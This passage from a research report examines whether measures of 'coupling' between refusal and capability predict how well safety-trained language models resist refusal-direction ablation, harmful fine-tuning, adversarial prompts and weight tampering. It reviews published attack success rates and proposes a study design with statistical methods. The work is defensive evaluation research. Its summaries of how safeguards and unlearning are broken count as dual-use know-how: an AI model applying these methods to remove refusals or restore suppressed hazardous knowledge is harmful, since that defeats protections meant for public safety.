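| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (safety training removed) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B showed a clear difference between a targeted intervention and its control. Pushing it away from refusal produced 16 compliant answers, compared with 8 for the control, which is a much weaker effect than in the dissociated models. But four safety-trained models are too few to tell much about how common the problem is. Even if they were a random sample, finding no case among them would be compatible with a true frequency of about one in two.

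The circuit-breaker result also shows that passing a small test guarantees little. That model never complied in any condition, but Schwinn's stronger attack and Hossain and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning both broke models with circuit breakers. Jiang and colleagues didn't fine-tune the released models, so we can't tell from their survey whether the two interventions would have predicted which of them broke first.

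### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of models. It examines whether tampering with a model's weights or activations could help an evaluator anticipate adversarial prompts that nobody has invented yet. Tampering is a harsher test than prompting because it gives the evaluator more power than someone who can only send text.

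Most of their models had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge rather than teach refusal. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. One released TAR model brought the total to 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering: optimised disturbances of the input's numerical form, optimised disturbances of a middle layer, pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. They didn't include refusal-direction ablation.

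The outcome was the gain in accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge. Some of the models were barely usable, so Che and colleagues weighted each one by an unlearning score. If K is accuracy on the suppressed knowledge, U is general ability, and M and M′ are the model before and after unlearning, the score is:

( [K(M) − K(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)] ) / ( K(M) − chance )

For the best circuit-breaker model, K fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and U fell by about 0.01. The score is the drop in K minus the drop in U (0.43), divided by the gap between K's starting value and chance (0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45), which gives 0.96. For the best TAR model, K fell by 0.42 but U fell by 0.38, so the score is 0.09. The weighting works like a gradual utility bound, because a badly damaged model gets little weight.

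These results are for the best version from each method. RMU misdirects activations on the unwanted material, ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, and RepNoise makes the activations resemble random noise. Gradient difference raises the loss on the material, and PB&J removes selected directions from the activations.

| Method | Accuracy before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Unlearning score |
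|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Accuracy before the attack, a static score, did not help predict the effect of tampering. ELM had the lowest accuracy before the attack and the highest after it. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after the attack is about −0.6, though the starting scores are so close together that this may be mostly noise.

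Across all 65 models, three principal components accounted for 89% of the variation in results on the 11 attacks, so a model's results on a few attacks are quite informative about its results on the rest. Results on the five prompt attacks were especially similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. Results from fine-tuning on biology papers differed most from the others, while results from pruning and from fine-tuning on harmless text were much like those from the prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

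Part of this structure probably comes from how the models were made. A model that has forgotten little can't regain much under any attack. If its accuracy is still 65%, it can gain only about 5 points before reaching the original level, while a model at 26% can gain 44. Versions saved early in training would therefore show small gains under every attack, which makes the attacks look related. The weighting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it for versions saved partway through training. Eight versions from one training run are also far from independent, as Che and colleagues acknowledge, so the 65 models provide much less information than 65 separately trained ones would.

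### A ceiling is different from a ranking

Che and colleagues found that milder forms of tampering helped to rank models. The success of each form (perturbing the input embeddings, perturbing a middle layer, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text) correlated positively with the success of prompt attacks.

Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper bound. The better of its two versions recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so an evaluator could use it as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. But a good upper bound can still rank models poorly. If fine-tuning restored every model to 70%, it would beat every prompt attack without showing which model is safest against prompts. The results for the eight best model versions are close to this, because tampering brought seven of them to between 57% and 71%. Across the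 eight, the gains from the best prompt attack and the best tampering have a rank correlation of only about 0.3.

The researchers also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, prompt attacks alone gave a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual results (59% of the variation explained), and adding tampering attacks to the pool raised it to 0.83 (69%). Prompt attacks therefore provided most of the predictive power. Tampering attacks evidently add something, but a bigger pool also offers more combinations to choose from, so selection may account for some of the gain.

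A stricter test used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only researchers affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. The correlations were weaker than before, although pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still had some predictive power. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. When the institute's own biology test replaced the multiple-choice test, most forms of tampering added little to what the models' ordinary multiple-choice scores predicted. Tampering may therefore reveal more about new attacks on a familiar task than about a new task.

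Che and colleagues repeated the exercise on refusal, which is closer to the question of coupling. They took nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B, including ones trained with circuit breakers, TAR and latent adversarial training, and one trained to comply with everything. Three components now explained 96% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompt attacks. This time there was no clear evidence that tampering correlated with ordinary prompt attacks, but it did correlate well with a private multi-turn attack. With so few models, the one that complies with everything could produce much of that correlation on its own.

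Test attacks of this kind take little compute. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps. One of the automated prompt attacks took more than 5,000 forward passes. A single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight unlearning methods. A developer could run several such tests on every candidate model. The study didn't measure a coupling score, so it doesn't show whether these tests predict resistance better than one.

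### Does resistance to fine-tuning go with resistance to ablation?

If resistance were a single general property, testing a model with one attack would be enough to predict its resistance to every attack. A small set of results from Kuo and colleagues allows a rough check. They attacked versions of Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning on data that was one-tenth harmful and by refusal-direction ablation. The defences include SEAM, TAR, RepNoise, and Vaccine, which trains the model while disturbing its activations. The last three models were trained against simulated ablation (ART), either alone or on top of another defence.

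| Model | Attack success, fine-tuning | Attack success, ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The rank correlation for n models depends on d, the difference between a model's rank under one attack and its rank under the other:

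ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n (n² − 1) )

For the five models without ART, ranks on the fine-tuning test and on resistance to ablation never differ by more than one place. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Adding the three ART models raises the sum to 74, and ρ falls to 1 − 444/504, or 0.12. On these figures, the fine-tuning test looks like a good guide to ablation resistance only when the ART models are left out.

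Most of the change comes from one model, ART, which has the highest attack success under fine-tuning and the lowest under ablation. That difference of seven places contributes 49 of the 74 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without ART, the correlation across the other seven models is 0.68.

The choice of methods explains this. RepNoise, SEAM, Vaccine and TAR were designed to withstand fine-tuning, so any protection they give against ablation is a by-product, perhaps of more thorough safety training. ART was designed to withstand ablation and does nothing against fine-tuning. Two kinds of resistance can appear closely correlated when all the defences sampled come from the same family, and adding a single defence aimed at a different attack can weaken that correlation. The figures of 0.8 and 0.12 therefore each describe a particular collection of models, rather than the true correlation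 between resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to ablation. The same would apply to a correlation between a coupling score and resistance.

There are also too few models, with results too close together, to support a firm conclusion. With five models, 8 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one about 7% of the time. Adding a sixth, Booster, which had a fine-tuning success rate of 71.8%, could give a correlation anywhere from 0.54 to 0.89, depending on its rank under ablation. Five of the eight models in the table have fine-tuning rates between 73.4% and 76.8%, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. If ART's rate had been 3.5 points lower, the correlation across all eight would be 0.60 instead of 0.12.

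The outcome is also uncertain. With TAR, ablation succeeded on 26% of requests in Kuo and colleagues' main results but 83% here. With SEAM, the rate rose from 73% to 98%, so the order of the two defences stayed the same, but the gap between them shrank from 47 points to 15. The two experiments used different judges and different requests from the same collection. The table also has no capability scores, so it is unclear whether some of the lower rates come from damaged models.

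*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found a similar lack of transfer in three other open models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Their defences were meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but harmful responses rose substantially when attackers ablated refusal or combined a malicious system prompt with a prefilled answer. A test attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. ART looked no better than having no defence under Kuo and colleagues' fine-tuning attack, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have discarded the method that best resisted ablation.

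## How should a study of predictive validity be designed?

Most studies measure coupling or test attacks, but not both on the same models. No published study seems to score coupling in models from many training methods and then compare the scores with the results of ablation, adversarial prompts and harmful fine-tuning. Researchers could run such a study with existing methods, at least on models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Besides comparing many models trained in different ways, it would need a smaller experiment that deliberately changes coupling.

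### Which models to train

The researchers should start from base models, because a finished chat model already contains safety training that outsiders can't inspect. They would train each base model on the same data to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They would then train separate copies of each model with circuit breakers, TAR, SEAM and HARC, the recognition-coupling method. Other copies would get additional standard refusal training, so that every copy receives a similar amount of safety training.

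Three base models from different developers would be a reasonable minimum, because the same training can help one model and hurt another. When Chua and colleagues combined HARC with DPO, the average attack score fell from 0.092 to 0.015 on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 0.133 to 0.260 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Every method should also train on the same data. Chua and colleagues trained DPO on a different collection from HARC, so the gap between the two partly reflects the data. The shared set could pair each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and also include ordinary conversations. The extra standard training should use DPO, which learns from the harmful answers as well as the refusals. Otherwise, a difference between methods could come from exposure to harmful text.

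The study should apply each method at several strengths, for example by using three different weights on its main loss term. With only one strength per method, the models would form five clusters, and researchers could not separate the effect of coupling from the effects of other differences between the methods. Published default settings may also represent a method poorly. When Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences, the models lost less capability in five of six cases. With Booster, for example, the Llama 3 chat model lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 14.

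The researchers should require each model to meet a minimum capability score before any attack, such as 90% of the score of a model with standard refusal training. The released TAR model would fail this test. If TAR fails at every strength, the researchers should report that result, but they shouldn't count those models as resistant in the main comparison.

The researchers should repeat the safety training with at least three random seeds. Three base models, five methods, three strengths and three seeds make 135 models. Attacking them would take far more compute than training them, since 40 fine-tuning trials per model come to 5,400 runs for a single type of attack.

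### Scoring the models before attacking them

Before any attack, the researchers should write down the formulas, prompts and layers, compute the scores and deposit a dated copy. The people running the attacks shouldn't see the scores. The coupling scores would include:

- capability lost per unit of refusal removed
- the overlap between safety weights and capability weights
- the cosine between harmful and benign gradients
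- the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions
- the increase in refusal per unit of push along the harmfulness direction

Researchers should record each model's ordinary refusal rate, its capability and the result of a short test attack, because a coupling score is useful only if it improves on predictions made from these measures alone.

Layers need particular care, since the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes so much with depth. Chua and colleagues have a rule for choosing layers that uses no attack results. Let c₁ be that cosine just before the answer and c₂ the same cosine during the answer. Let a_h be the cosine between the two harmfulness directions (before and during the answer), and a_r the cosine between the two refusal directions. The score for a layer is:

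(1 − |c₁|) · (1 − |c₂|) · |a_h| · |a_r|

If c₁ is 0.2, c₂ is 0.3, a_h is 0.8 and a_r is 0.9, the layer scores 0.40. If c₁ and c₂ both rise to 0.9, the score falls below 0.01. The rule picks layers where harmfulness and refusal are separate from each other but each is stable over time. When Chua and colleagues plotted the scores against relative depth, the curves for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models overlapped, so the rule may work for new models.

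The layer-selection rule favours layers where the cosine is low, so it would be a poor way to choose where to measure the cosine itself. The researchers could measure the cosine at fixed relative depths and use the rule to choose where to push activations along the harmfulness direction. They should apply the rule once for each base model, to a refusal-trained copy that is not used again in the study, and use the selected layers for every version of that model.

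Computing the capability lost per unit of refusal removed requires attacking the model with an ablation. The study should not reuse that ablation or its test requests to measure outcomes.

Researchers can record the theory's predictions in advance. HARC models should score high on recognition coupling and resist adversarial prompts, but Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC. A recognition score should therefore predict resistance to adversarial prompts much better than resistance to fine-tuning. If it predicted both equally well, it would more likely reflect how thorough the safety training was.

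### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found. They ran eight kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests per model, and judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score. A model judge, Qwen3 30B, rates whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. These are the success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models:

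| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less widely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the least successful under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to it and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, so keyword matching evidently overstates this attack's success. The model judge may understate it, since the judge counted only 3 successes for Vicuna and nobody checked its decisions against independent human labels.

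In a study of coupling, errors like these would favour some training methods over others. Circuit breakers and SEAM can leave a model writing gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, so keyword matching would make these defences look worst exactly when they work. The scoring system that the model judge followed avoids this problem. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and convincing the answer is, the score is:

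(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

An answer rated 5 and 4 scores 0.88, while gibberish rated 1 and 1 scores 0. The researchers should also report r, s and c separately, because a refusal and a nonsensical attempt to help would both score 0.

Researchers should save every answer and have two judges, built on models from different developers, score the same answers. People should also label a random sample of answers from each combination of training method and attack, without knowing which model wrote them. Neither judge should help run the attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3 30B was a judge and also helped run PAP and PAIR.

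### Budgets, bounds and thresholds

For each class of attack, the researchers would fix a budget and an outcome in advance, and add at least one attack that no defence was trained on:

| Attack class | Same budget for every model | Main outcome | Attack unlike any used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction ablation | Number of edited versions tried | Highest compliance within the utility bound | Weight edits optimised without a refusal direction |
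| Adversarial prompts | Number of answers per request | Share of requests broken after 1, 10 and 100 answers | A private attack from an outside team |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Number of trials and training steps | Steps until 80% compliance, and highest harmfulness within the utility bound | Harmful data from a new source, and harmless data |

For ablation and fine-tuning, the researchers should choose the best version on one set of requests and report its compliance on another. They should measure capability on that same version.

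Equal budgets matter because extra attempts raise the success rate even if the attack itself is no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 60% after 90 attempts. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When both were limited to five answers per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

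The researchers should also repeat the plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, as often as they repeat the attack, because some of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from asking many times. When Nguyen and colleagues took one answer from Llama 2 for each of 50 plain requests, the model judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and Nguyen and colleagues' own informal reading put the share at about 42%.

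A curve of attack success against budget is more informative than a single success rate. Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would make a model start a compliant answer. The search succeeded on all 25 requests with the dissociated Llama model and on 22 with the original, but its successful runs took a median of 21 steps with the dissociated model and 166 with the original. Attacks that use the same number of answers from a model can also differ in effort, so researchers should record gradient calculations and calls to helper models as well.

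Hossain and colleagues' limit of a 10% fall in MMLU-Pro is a good starting point for the utility bound. In their data, when MMLU-Pro fell by at least that much, each of four other tests did too in 79 to 89% of cases. But these figures don't show whether a model can lose other abilities while keeping its MMLU-Pro score, and a bound on MMLU-Pro alone would miss such losses. Researchers should therefore apply the bound to several tests, including tests of writing and instruction following.

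The tests also need more than the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, especially for weak models. If a model starts with a score of 0.18, as the released TAR model does, a 10% relative drop is only 1.8 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points.

Reporting the results with a 10% bound on capability loss, a 20% bound and no bound would help, because cost coupling implies that the results should differ. A tightly coupled model might comply fully after an attack that badly damages its capabilities, but not after one that preserves them. If a cost-coupling score predicted compliance equally well with and without the bound, capability damage would probably not explain the prediction. If an attacker keeps an untouched copy of the model for ordinary work, the attacked model's performance on general tests matters less than how specific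 and convincing its harmful answers are.

The number of training steps a model takes to reach a compliance threshold shows how much harmful training it withstands, even if every model eventually breaks. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the dissociated models on data similar to the data used to create them, their first test, after 5 steps, came too late to show any differences among the models. Testing after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps would capture early differences with little extra work. Researchers should use the same training settings for every model in this test, since steps can vary in size. If a model never crosses the threshold, they should record that instead of entering the last step as its result.

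### Controls

Comparing an attack with random directions shows whether it works because it targets refusal or because it disturbs the model. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the dissociated Gemma model's activations at one layer along its harmful direction, by 6% of their typical length, compliance rose from 0 to 96%. A push of the same length along a random direction left compliance at 0. For ablation, removing the same number of random directions isn't a fair comparison, because activations usually extend much less far along a random direction than along the refusal direction, so removing the random one changes them less. The researchers should instead make the random ablation change the activations by the same amount as the refusal ablation.

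They should also match the effort that goes into optimising it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. These were the heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, according to a probe. With a simple edit based on average activations, editing them worked much better than editing 16 random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well, and both did about as well as an optimised edit to all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probe's results.

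A coupling study could mislead by comparing an optimised attack on the refusal direction with an unoptimised random one. Some random controls should therefore start from a random direction or layer and be optimised with the same search as the real attack. If these controls succeed just as often, the real attack's success is weak evidence about the refusal direction in particular.

The study should also include a dissociated version of each base model, since Jiang and colleagues have shown that such models pass static checks but fail under intervention. The attacks are too weak if they don't expose this weakness. A coupling score that is the same for the dissociated model and the original can't detect this kind of fragility, even if it works well on ordinary models.

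The study needs to test for over-refusal because a model can resist attacks by refusing nearly everything, as models trained with RepBend did. The researchers could exclude from the main comparison any model whose refusal rate on harmless requests is at least, say, 5 percentage points higher than that of the version with standard refusal training.

When testing each score, the researchers should exclude models made with any method that trains on it. They would exclude SEAM models when testing the gradient cosine, HARC models when testing the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions, and TAR models when testing a short fine-tuning test. Each exclusion leaves 108 of the 135 models. The researchers can still use the excluded models to test other scores. For example, SEAM models would help test whether recognition coupling predicts resistance to prompts.

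### Changing coupling on purpose

Even with these controls, a coupling score could predict resistance because both depend on something else about the training. A measurement can also describe a model's workings correctly without predicting what happens when someone changes the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on factual knowledge.

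They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To find where the model carries a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and record the probability of the right answer, p_clean.
2. Add noise to the numbers that represent "Paris", which lowers the probability to p_noised.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and record the new probability, p_restored.

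The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the effect is 0.5. Hase and colleagues then edited the weights at a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured how close the probability of that answer came to 1. The tracing effect was a poor predictor of success, although one would expect edits to work best at the layers that carry the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

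The edits averaged 99% success at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain at most layers. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did best when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing. A coupling score may likewise predict well only when the outcome closely resembles the measurement.

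Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit to a different layer can override it. Refusal may be similar. A coupling score describes how refusal depends on other things in the current model, but an attacker wants to know whether any change would get around that dependence. Their experiments used short factual statements in one older model, with checks on a second, so they aren't evidence about coupling. They do show why a study of predictive validity needs to change coupling directly and test whether resistance changes too.

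For recognition coupling, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Take one refusal-trained copy of each base model and make several further copies.
2. Train them all on the same data for the same number of steps, with the same refusal and preservation terms. Vary only the weight on the coupling term, from zero upwards.
3. Train one more copy with a sham coupling term, which ties together two random directions.
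4. From each run, choose a saved version whose refusal rates on plain harmful requests and on harmless ones are both within 2 percentage points of a common target.
5. Check that coupling has changed, using a measure outside the training loss, and then attack every version.

Chua and colleagues already did much of step 2 by adding HARC's loss terms one at a time, but they didn't hold ordinary refusals fixed. On Qwen, the full version refused fewer harmless requests than the version without coupling. That makes HARC's lower attack score more impressive, but it also means the coupling term changed something besides coupling.

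HARC's loss rewards the two signals separately, so a more direct version would push the activations of harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction during training and teach the model to refuse in response. An opposite version would teach the model to ignore the push. The experiment could then lower coupling as well as raise it, while both models kept refusing plain harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues' work suggests this is feasible. When they trained their dissociated models to give way to an internal push, they accepted only versions that refused at least 90% of harmful requests without the push, or came within 5 percentage points of the original's refusal rate if that was lower.

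For cost coupling, researchers could vary the weight on SEAM's gradient-cosine term and keep its other terms fixed. A sham version would push the benign gradient to oppose the gradient of an unrelated harmless task. If a model trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning as well as one trained with real SEAM, the protection would come from general fragility under training, not from a link between safety and capability.

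A coupling score might predict resistance across the 135 models even if changing a model's coupling does not change its resistance. Developers could still use such a score to compare models, but they would have no reason to train for a higher one. If they did, the score might stop predicting resistance.

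## How should the results of such a study be analysed?

A single correlation between coupling score and resistance across all models would combine two relationships that can be completely different, one across training methods and one among models trained by the same method.

### Correlations across and within methods

The data in this table are invented. Each of four training methods produced three models. Coupling is a score from 0 to 100, and resistance is the percentage of harmful requests that the model still doesn't fulfil after a fixed attack.

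| Method | Coupling of the three models | Resistance of the three models | Average coupling | Average resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 22, 16, 22 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20, 30, 40 | 38, 44, 38 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 30, 40, 50 | 52, 46, 52 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 40, 50, 60 | 68, 74, 68 | 50 | 70 |

The correlation across all 12 models is 0.79, and the correlation between the four pairs of averages is 0.99. To find the within-method correlation, researchers subtract each method's averages (x̄ and ȳ) from its models' coupling x and resistance y:

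r_within = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

For method A, the differences are −10, 0 and 10 for coupling and 2, −4 and 2 for resistance. Their products are −20, 0 and 20, which add up to zero. The products also add up to zero for each of the other three methods, so the within-method correlation is 0.

The correlation of 0.99 supports the claim that methods with higher average coupling produced more resistant models. It doesn't show that coupling was the reason, since method D might also have used the most safety data. It also wouldn't help a developer who has settled on method D and must choose among its three models. That developer needs the within-method correlation. This is also somewhat better evidence about causes, because anything a method's models share can't explain differences between them. It still isn't conclusive, because training a model for longer could raise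 its coupling and resistance separately.

The correlation can also be strong within methods but weak between them. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives an invented example with 10 people measured five times each, in which the correlation is 0.96 within people and 0.13 across their averages. A coupling score with this pattern would help a developer tune one method but would be nearly useless for comparing methods.

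In a study with several base models, researchers should subtract from each measurement the average for its combination of method and base model. Otherwise, differences between base models would affect the within-method correlation.

### Lessons from research on generalisation

Researchers have faced the same problem in studying generalisation, which is how well a trained model performs on new data. They have proposed dozens of measures of a trained network that are meant to predict it. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested 40 of these measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. The main set had 2,187 networks, one for each combination of seven training settings, such as depth and learning rate, with three values per setting.

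They first looked at every pair of networks and checked whether the measure and the outcome put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

They then calculated τ in small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all groups and settings to get Ψ. A measure that captured a network's depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. A gradient cosine that only distinguished SEAM models from the rest would have the same weakness.

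One well-known measure, based on the largest singular values of the weight matrices, had a τ of −0.537, although theory predicted a positive value. Researchers should therefore include the sign of each correlation in the predictions they record in advance, so that a strong correlation with the wrong sign isn't counted as support.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages like Ψ hide failures. They compared pairs of training configurations that differed in one setting, with 10 random seeds for each configuration and so 100 pairs of networks per comparison. If C is the measure and G the outcome for one network, and C′ and G′ are the values for the other, the sign-error is the average over pairs of:

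½ [ 1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C) ]

The sign-error is 0 if the measure always predicts the right order, 1 if it never does, and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst comparison. Each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 1 in at least one comparison, including measures that did well on average. They also dropped comparisons in which the outcomes differed by less than the noise. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths remained, because width barely affected the outcome.

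A study of coupling should also report its worst comparisons, but with three seeds per configuration it shouldn't rely on them alone. Suppose a score clearly separates two configurations but is unrelated to resistance. There are 20 equally likely ways to divide six models ranked by resistance into two groups of three, so the score will get all nine pairs wrong about one time in 20. A study with 100 such comparisons would produce several of these failures by chance. Reporting the share of comparisons with a sign-error below 0.5 would also be useful.

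A trend that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are pooled, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, later found a real case among 54 networks that read house numbers. Within each group of networks with the same depth, a measure of the shape of the weight matrices' spectrum fell as accuracy rose. When they pooled the groups, the measure rose with accuracy.

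Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that a measure can change drastically even when the network's performance doesn't. Switching the training algorithm of one image classifier changed a popular measure, the path norm, from roughly 100,000 to roughly 0.1, while the error rate on new images hardly changed. Another measure was much steadier but gave nearly the same values for easy and hard datasets. They recommend auditing every new measure for the kind of fragility the path norm showed. To test a coupling score this way, researchers could retrain a few models with a slightly different learning rate. If resistance stays the same but the score changes as much as it does between methods, the score is too fragile to use.

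### How many independent models?

The number of models a study needs depends on the smallest correlation it should be able to detect. The usual calculation uses Fisher's transformation of the correlation r:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

With N independent models, the estimate of z has a variance of about 1/(N − 3), as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% significance level, N is approximately:

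N = ( (1.96 + 0.84) / z )² + 3

| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |
| 0.7 | about 14 |

Models trained by the same method aren't independent. Their similarity is usually expressed as an intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in resistance that lies between methods. (This is different from the within-method correlation between coupling and resistance.) With m models per method, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the required sample:

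design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Suppose a study has 60 checkpoints (saved versions of models), 10 from each of six methods, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so the 60 checkpoints carry about as much information as 60/8.2, or roughly 7, independent models. The smallest correlation the study could detect is therefore about 0.87, but a researcher who ignored the clustering would calculate it as 0.36.

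More checkpoints from the same methods would add little information. Even 100 per method would provide only as much as 7.5 independent models. Matching 29 independent models would take 24 methods with 10 models each, or 26 methods with three models each. The second design needs 78 models instead of 240, so using more methods with fewer models per method is more efficient.

These figures are exact only if every model from a method has the same coupling score. If the scores vary within methods and also have an intraclass correlation of 0.8, a common approximation is to multiply the two correlations. The design effect is then 1 + 0.64 × 9 = 6.8, and the 60 checkpoints provide about as much information as 9 independent models.

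The same 60 checkpoints are much better suited to the within-method question. Bakdash and Marusich's method leaves 6 × 9 − 1 = 53 degrees of freedom, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.37. But this assumes that each method's 10 checkpoints come from separate training runs rather than one.

This is a problem for the design with 135 models, because they come from only five methods. With ρ at 0.8, they provide about as much information as 18 independent models if each combination of method and base model is a separate cluster, or about 6 if each method is a single cluster. The design is well suited to comparing models within a method, but not to comparing methods. Adding RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster, ART, INSEP and RepBend at one or two strengths each would help more than adding seeds.

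The value of 0.8 for ρ is an assumption. In education research, ρ is usually between 0 and 0.2, but models trained on the same data with the same loss are probably more alike than students in the same class. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which prompts broke two models trained by the same recipe, and found a correlation of 0.85 for one collection of prompts and 0.77 for jailbreaks written by people. These figures can't replace a pilot study, because they measure whether the same prompts break both models rather than the intraclass correlation of overall resistance.

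The same paper found that changing the safety data lowered the first correlation to 0.39 but left the second at 0.82. Depending on the attack, models that use the same method with different safety data may therefore be less alike than their shared method suggests.

### Does coupling improve on cheaper predictors?

The baseline measures in the study are each model's ordinary refusal rate, its capability and the result of a short test attack, and model size is worth adding. To test whether coupling improves on them, researchers can fit two equations:

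baseline: resistance = a + b₁ · refusal + b₂ · capability + b₃ · log(size) + b₄ · test attack

full: the baseline + b₅ · coupling

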